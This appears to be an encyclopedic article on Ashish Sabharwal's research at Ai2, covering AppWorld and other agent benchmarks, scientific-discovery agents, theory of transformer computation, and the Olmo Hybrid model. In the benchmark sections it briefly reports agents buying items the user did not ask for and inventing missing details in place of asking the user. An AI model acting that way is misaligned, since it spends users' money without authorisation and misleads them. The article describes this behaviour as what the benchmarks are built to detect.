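After the exam result, the team turned to machine reasoning more generally. Sabharwal and Kyle Richardson, another frequent co-author, wrote *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2022). They expressed SAT problems in English and used known results about hard random formulas to choose difficult ones. Language models trained on enough hard examples did surprisingly well, but those trained on easier examples did not learn a method that worked on harder problems.

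### Splitting questions into steps

Another way to handle hard questions is decomposition, which splits a question into simpler ones. To find the country where the director of *Titanic* was born, for example, a system can first answer "Who directed *Titanic*?" and then use that answer to form the next question, "Where was James Cameron born?"

In 2021, Khot, Khashabi, Richardson, Clark and Sabharwal built a system in which one model learned to write such questions for two existing solvers, one that found answers in text and one that was a calculator. Their later method, Decomposed Prompting (2023), needs no training. A prompt with a few worked examples shows a language model how to split a task, and each step goes to a separate prompt, a search engine or an ordinary program. To join the third letters of the words in a phrase, for example, one prompt splits the phrase into words, another finds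 the third letter of each, and the last joins the letters. Each prompt needs examples of only one operation, and researchers can replace a prompt that makes mistakes with a program that does the step correctly.

Splitting a task into more steps creates more chances to make a mistake. ADaPT, which Archiki Prasad developed with Khot, Sabharwal and others, therefore lets a model attempt the whole task first and splits it only if the attempt fails. If a sub-task fails, ADaPT splits that too. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, ADaPT raised the success rate by up to 28 percentage points over the methods it was compared with.

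Models can also answer some multi-step questions without completing every step. If a passage about Cameron mentions only one country, a model can name it without knowing who directed the film. Harsh Trivedi, Niranjan Balasubramanian, Khot and Sabharwal designed MuSiQue (2022) to prevent such shortcuts. They built about 25,000 questions by linking two to four simpler ones, keeping only combinations in which each step depended on the previous answer. A model that considered only one step at a time scored 30 points lower than it did on comparable earlier questions.

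### AppWorld

By 2023, Khot was working on agents and benchmarks for them, according to his *CV*. An agent is a language model that takes actions and uses the results to decide what to do next. For AppWorld (2024), Trivedi, Khot, Sabharwal, Balasubramanian and five others built a set of simulated everyday apps in which an agent could make mistakes without harming anyone.

The nine apps include versions of Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo, with data for about 100 fictional people. An agent operates them through 457 APIs, or commands that a program can call. According to *ProST* (2025), the average task involves 1.8 apps and about 50 lines of code. The agent can write a few lines, run them, read the result and continue, so it does not have to plan the whole program in advance.

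Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the items on a shopping list that a roommate sent. The agent has to find the message, log in to the shopping app, search for each product and place the order. If the cart already contained a lamp and the agent buys that too, it has completed the request but also spent money on something the user did not ask for.

AppWorld's tests catch this kind of collateral damage by comparing the apps' databases before and after the task. *HyperAgent* (2026) says the tests check that the agent made the requested changes and no unintended ones, and that its answer is correct if the task asks for one. Checking the final state is fairer than comparing the agent's actions with a reference solution, because there are usually many correct ways to do a task.

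The benchmark has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios, with three versions of each. Of these, 168 tasks form the normal test set and 417 the challenge set, which needs longer sequences of actions and may involve apps that do not appear in the training tasks. The main score is the percentage of tasks for which an agent passes every test:

| Model | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 48.8% | 30.2% |
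| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 24.4% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, basic prompt (2026 test) | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, optimized prompt (2026 test) | 68.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | not reported | 85.3%, on part of the set |

The 2024 scores are each model's best on Princeton University's leaderboards *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge*. GPT-4o was the strongest model at release but was inconsistent, solving all three versions of a scenario only 32.1% of the time on the normal set and 13.0% on the challenge set.

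Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported the two results for gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, in *GEPA-Curator*. They used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite the prompt based on the agent's attempts at training tasks, without changing the model. The large gain shows that an AppWorld score depends heavily on the prompt as well as the model.

GPT-5.5's score comes from *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer benchmark that modifies 34 of the challenge scenarios. The model also solved every version of 70.6% of the scenarios. The two percentages match 87 of 102 tasks and 24 of 34 scenarios, so they almost certainly cover only the scenarios chosen for the new benchmark.

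AppWorld won the Best Resource Paper award at ACL 2024, the main conference on computational linguistics. Saarland University's *ACL 2024 Awards for LST Contributions!* (2024) lists Sabharwal among the winners.

### Agents that have to ask

The original AppWorld tasks contain all the information an agent needs. AppWorld-UL, which Sabharwal also co-wrote, tests whether an agent notices when information is missing and asks the user. For example, an agent asked to exchange a shirt for a larger one may find that the user bought several shirts or that the larger size is out of stock. The user may also have asked the agent to check before paying a higher price.

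Chen and colleagues made 516 such tasks by altering existing ones. Of these, 306 involve one kind of problem and 210 combine two or three. Because the researchers removed or changed the information themselves, they know which questions the agent has to ask. Another language model plays the user. It can give the answers on a prepared list, but it avoids any other question or tells the agent to decide. The researchers checked 312 of its replies and found four errors.

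In one task, the user's brother has sent a shopping list and some money, but the amount does not match the total price. The user has warned the agent that the brother often forgets to mention items. If the agent asks about the difference, it learns that the brother also wants a shredder. It fails if it orders only what is on the list.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the six models tested, completing 48.6% of the tasks and asking all the necessary questions. On tasks that combined several problems, it completed 35.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% overall. It completed 78.1% when the researchers gave it all the user's answers at the start, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to help. The model could usually do the task once it had the missing information, so most of the difficulty came from getting that information.

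In failed attempts, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. Some did not notice that anything was wrong, and others invented the missing details. Asking more questions was not enough, because some agents asked many irrelevant ones or forgot the original instructions after getting a useful answer.

### Automated scientific discovery

Aristo now focuses on agents for scientific discovery. According to the dblp bibliography, Sabharwal co-authored both projects described here with Clark and Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder.

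DiscoveryBench, which the team released in 2024, tests whether an agent can reach a scientific finding from data. The agent gets one or more datasets, a description of their contents and a research question. It writes and runs code to analyze the data, then states a hypothesis. The benchmark compares the hypothesis with the known finding on the conditions under which it holds, the variables involved and the relationship between them. It has 264 tasks from published research in six fields and 903 artificial ones. The best system in the original tests scored about 25%.

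In *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise* (2025), the agent starts without a research question and must choose what to investigate. Dhruv Agarwal, the first author, was an intern on the Aristo team that summer, working with Majumder, Clark and Sabharwal. The paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference under the name AutoDiscovery.

The system looks for results that change a language model's mind. It asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true and uses the answers to estimate a probability distribution for its belief. An agent then tests the hypothesis on the data, and the system asks again with the results included. Bayesian surprise measures how far the belief has moved:

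surprise = KL(belief after the results ‖ belief before them)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the results leave the belief unchanged. The system uses surprise as the reward in a tree search, where each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones. The search spends more time on lines of investigation that have produced surprises but still tries others.

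On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, the method found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the model than other search methods did with the same budget. This comparison favors a method designed to maximize surprise, so the reactions of human experts are better evidence. The experts also found about two-thirds of the discoveries surprising. A surprising result can still be unimportant or come from a faulty analysis, so a scientist would have to check it before relying on it.

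## Research on what transformers can compute, and present role

While building agents with the Aristo team, Sabharwal has studied what language models can compute in principle. He has done much of this work with William Merrill, who was at New York University when it began and is now at Ai2. They use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. As in the proof complexity that Sabharwal studied under Paul Beame, they aim to prove limits that hold for any choice of settings.

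### Transformers and constant-depth circuits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. The layers run one after another, but within a layer the model can process all positions at once. This parallelism makes it practical to train transformers on trillions of tokens, but also limits what they can compute.

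To find the limit, Merrill and Sabharwal compared transformers with circuits. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates can test whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. These circuits have constant depth, meaning that the number of gates on the longest path from input to output doesn't depend on the input's length. They also have polynomial size, meaning that the total number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its cube.

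*The Parallelism Tradeoff*, first released in 2022, proved that a transformer stays within TC0 if its numeric precision grows logarithmically with input length. Such a model, given n tokens of input, stores each number in roughly log n bits, about what it needs to record a position in the input (20 bits can number a million positions). TC0 circuits, which have constant depth and use threshold gates, can add n such numbers, and can multiply and divide them, so they can reproduce a layer of the transformer. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole model also has constant depth.

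Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, tightened this limit by translating transformers into logic. Every log-precision transformer that sorts inputs into two classes has an equivalent sentence in first-order logic with one addition, a quantifier meaning "for at least half of the positions". Such a sentence might state that at least half of the tokens are the letter b. The translation works only from transformers to sentences, and they believed that many of these sentences have no equivalent transformer.

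### Tracking a long series of swaps

State tracking means following how a situation changes through a sequence of actions. For example, if someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, a model might have to work out from the list of swaps where the first cup ends up. A model may need the same ability to follow the values of variables in a program or the pieces in a chess game.

A person would update the arrangement after each swap, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. It could use fewer layers by combining each pair of neighboring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combining pairs of neighboring rearrangements, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model has layers.

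There might still be a cleverer method that needs only a fixed number of layers. The evidence against such a method involves NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size whose gates have at most two inputs. NC1 contains TC0, and David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking swaps of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if a transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied could track every series of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

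Complexity theorists generally believe that the two classes differ, but this was still unproved in May 2026, according to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026). The limit also concerns lists of unbounded length, so a particular model may still track 20 swaps perfectly. The theorem does not predict the length at which the model will start to fail.

### What chain of thought adds

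The TC0 limit applies to a transformer that answers as soon as it has processed its input. With chain of thought, the model first writes intermediate text, which it can use as memory. In the cup problem, it can write down the arrangement after each swap, so it has to apply only one swap at a time.

How much this helps depends on the number of steps, meaning the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, wrote CoT(t(n)) for the problems that transformers can solve with t(n) steps on an input of length n, and proved that:

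TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME and SPACE refer to the running time and memory of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The left side means that a transformer can carry out any Turing machine computation using one token per step of the machine. The right side means that t(n) tokens never give it more power than a machine with about t(n) + log n units of memory. These are the consequences for different numbers of steps:

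| Steps before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic (about 10 for 1,000 tokens of input) | At most those that need only logarithmic memory |
| Linear (proportional to the input) | All those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup problem |
| Polynomial (up to a fixed power of the input length) | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

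Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Polynomial chains are powerful but can be far too long to use. For example, if the number of steps is the square of the input length, an input of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million steps.

To prove the left side of the formula, they had to show that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols while moving along a tape. Each token of the chain records one step of the machine. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer must find the last token that recorded a change there. But attention computes averages, so position x after i steps is represented as x/i. The same position therefore has a different value at each step.

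They solved this with a technique they called the layer-norm hash, which scales the four numbers x/i, 1/i, −x/i and −1/i into a vector of length 1. The scaling cancels i, so the vector depends only on x. Two of these vectors have an inner product of 1 when the places match and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find the right token. The construction uses an idealized form of attention and a slight generalization of the normalization step in real transformers.

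### Padding and looping

Chain of thought is slow because the model must generate each token before starting the next. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal published results on two alternatives that keep more of the computation parallel. Padding adds filler symbols, such as dots, to the end of the input. The symbols contain no information, but each gives the model another position at which to compute. Looping runs the same block of layers several times, which makes the model deeper without adding parameters.

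Padding a transformer's input with a polynomial number of filler symbols lets it solve every problem in TC0, but none outside it. Without padding, attention makes about n² comparisons between positions in each layer for an input of length n, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. The filler symbols give the transformer enough room to reproduce any such circuit.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, looping can take a transformer beyond that limit. A transformer that loops a number of times proportional to log n can solve the cup problem by combining swaps in pairs. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds, while a chain of thought that records every swap needs more than a thousand tokens.

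A transformer with polynomial padding and about (log n)^d loops can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, the class defined by circuits with the same kinds of gates as TC0 but a depth of about (log n)^d. Together, the classes for all values of d make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Theorists generally believe that some problems in P are outside NC. If so, padding and looping on this scale cannot replace long chains of thought for those problems.

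In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Sabharwal and Anej Svete of ETH Zürich also used these results to study a different kind of language model, which begins with blanks and fills in several at a time over repeated rounds. They compared these rounds to loops, with the difference that the model chooses tokens partly at random.

Earlier theorems had often depended on small details of how researchers idealized a transformer. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, proved that with polynomial padding, most of these details do not affect which problems the model can solve. These include the type of attention, any precision beyond logarithmic, and the length of the list of numbers at each position, provided that each position has enough bits in total to record where it is. But if precision stays constant as the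 input grows, the model can solve only the problems in AC0, which is TC0 without threshold gates. Circuits in AC0 cannot determine, for example, whether at least half of their inputs are on.

### Olmo Hybrid

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model combines attention with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes text in order and updates a fixed-size memory after each token. Classical RNNs can track state but are hard to train in parallel. Newer linear RNNs avoid this problem with a simpler update. However, Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal had shown in 2024 that early linear RNNs, including Mamba, were limited to TC0 like transformers, and that a different kind of update could remove the limit.

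In Olmo Hybrid, three layers of a linear RNN called Gated DeltaNet alternate with one layer of attention. The RNN's memory is a matrix S, which it updates at each token t:

S(t) = S(t−1) · α(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

The vector k selects the part of the memory to change, and v is the new content. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory remains. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged.

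The factor of 2 makes swaps possible. Take a memory with two slots, let k be (1, −1)/√2, and let α and β be almost 1. The update then multiplies the old memory by a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchanges the two slots. Without the 2, every entry of the matrix would be one half, so both slots would end up with their average and the difference between them would be lost. The exchange matrix has an eigenvalue of −1, so the researchers call this feature "negative eigenvalues".

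An RNN's fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of a long text, while attention can look back at any part of it. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In their example, the model receives a list of bits, five pointers to places in the list, and a series of swaps among the pointers. It must output the bit that the first pointer selects after the swaps. A hybrid can track the swaps with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. An RNN alone lacks the memory to hold the list, and a transformer alone cannot track the swaps, assuming that the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ. With padding, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1.

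The team also trained small models on these problems, written as short programs. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, and the RNN's fell as the list of bits grew. The hybrid stayed almost perfect on swaps, bit lookup and the combined problem. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy on the combined problem fell to 57% at 128 swaps, where guessing would give about 50%.

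For the full-sized model, the team compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, an Ai2 transformer of almost the same size. They kept the training as similar as they could, using up to 6 trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. It predicted web text equally well with 35% fewer. These are the scores of the two models at the end of base training, before any training to follow instructions:

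| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Written answers | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| Long inputs (64,000 tokens) | 70.9 | 85.0 |

Part of the gain on long inputs came from preparing the model for them differently. With the method used for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9.

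Merrill led the project. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Sabharwal advised on the first experiments and made core technical contributions to the theory. Ai2 presented the model in October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models (Ai2, 2026).

### Objections to the theory

One objection is that a model may not learn everything it can express. A proof that a transformer can do a task shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. The objection does not apply to proofs that no transformer can do a task, since training cannot produce one that does. The experiments with short programs show that hybrids can learn the tasks the theory covers, at least at those lengths, but they do not explain why Olmo Hybrid also did better on MMLU, which has little to do with tracking swaps.

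Merrill and colleagues proposed that text contains many separate tasks, and that a more expressive model can learn a larger share of them from the same data. To measure how efficiently models learn, they trained transformers and hybrids with about 60 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the prediction error to this formula:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The theory predicts that a more expressive model will have a lower B and so need less data to reach the same error. With the same exponents for both designs, B was 83.7 for hybrids and 94.9 for transformers, a statistically clear difference. The researchers projected from their fits that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

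However, one of their experiments counts against this explanation. Removing negative eigenvalues, which had been essential for tracking swaps, made almost no difference to how well hybrids predicted the text of standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the error was 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without. There is good evidence that the hybrid is more efficient, but its ability to track swaps is probably not the main reason.

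The advantage also did not carry over to every task after further training. When the team applied part of Olmo 3's recipe for following instructions, the hybrid still did better than Olmo 3 on MMLU but scored 10.1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, compared with Olmo 3's 23.5. They suspected that some software settings and the training data, which they had developed for Olmo 3, were partly responsible.

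Another objection is that real models use a fixed number of bits, while the theory lets precision grow with input length. The difference does not weaken proofs of what transformers cannot do, because fewer bits cannot make a model more powerful. It matters more for proofs of what they can do, as the AC0 result of Svete and colleagues shows.

In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal argued that fixed precision is the less realistic assumption for inputs of practical length. To count or take a majority vote, a transformer may need to spread its attention evenly over the whole input, and with too few bits the small attention weights round to zero. By their calculation, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for more than 10^40 tokens, and another 16-bit format is precise enough for about 67 million. An 8-bit format reaches its limit at around 2,000 tokens, so their argument is much weaker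 for models that run in 8 bits.

Rounding also caused practical problems in Olmo Hybrid. After instruction training, its scores dropped sharply under some software settings, and storing the recurrent memory in 32 bits largely restored them. The team thought small errors were building up over repeated updates.

Other researchers have since proved an advantage for hybrids when models have constant rather than growing precision. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* shows that the advantage holds even when the models can write a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens. The proof does not depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, but it uses a restricted form of attention to show what the hybrid can do.

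### Present role and collaborators

Sabharwal was still at Ai2 in 2026. The Olmo Hybrid paper and his 2026 paper with Svete, Merrill and Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zürich both list Ai2 as his affiliation. His account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also listed Ai2 in June.

His current title is less certain. An older Ai2 profile lists him as a Senior Research Scientist. A late-2025 entry in the business directory The Org is headed "Principal Research Scientist," but its description still uses the older title. He may have been promoted, but Ai2 has not confirmed this in a public profile.

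Merrill, Svete and Yanhong Li are among his closest current collaborators on theory. The four wrote *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026). He also continues to work on question answering. He created MoNaCo (2026), a set of questions that require reasoning across dozens of documents, with Tomer Wolfson, Harsh Trivedi, Tushar Khot and others.

Sabharwal has made no known public statement of his own on AI safety or governance. The closest known example is in a 2022 paper on logic, where he and Merrill wrote that the limited understanding of how large models work raises concerns about safe deployment, fairness and accountability. The Olmo Hybrid team wrote that they had not studied how switching to a hybrid design affects safety.
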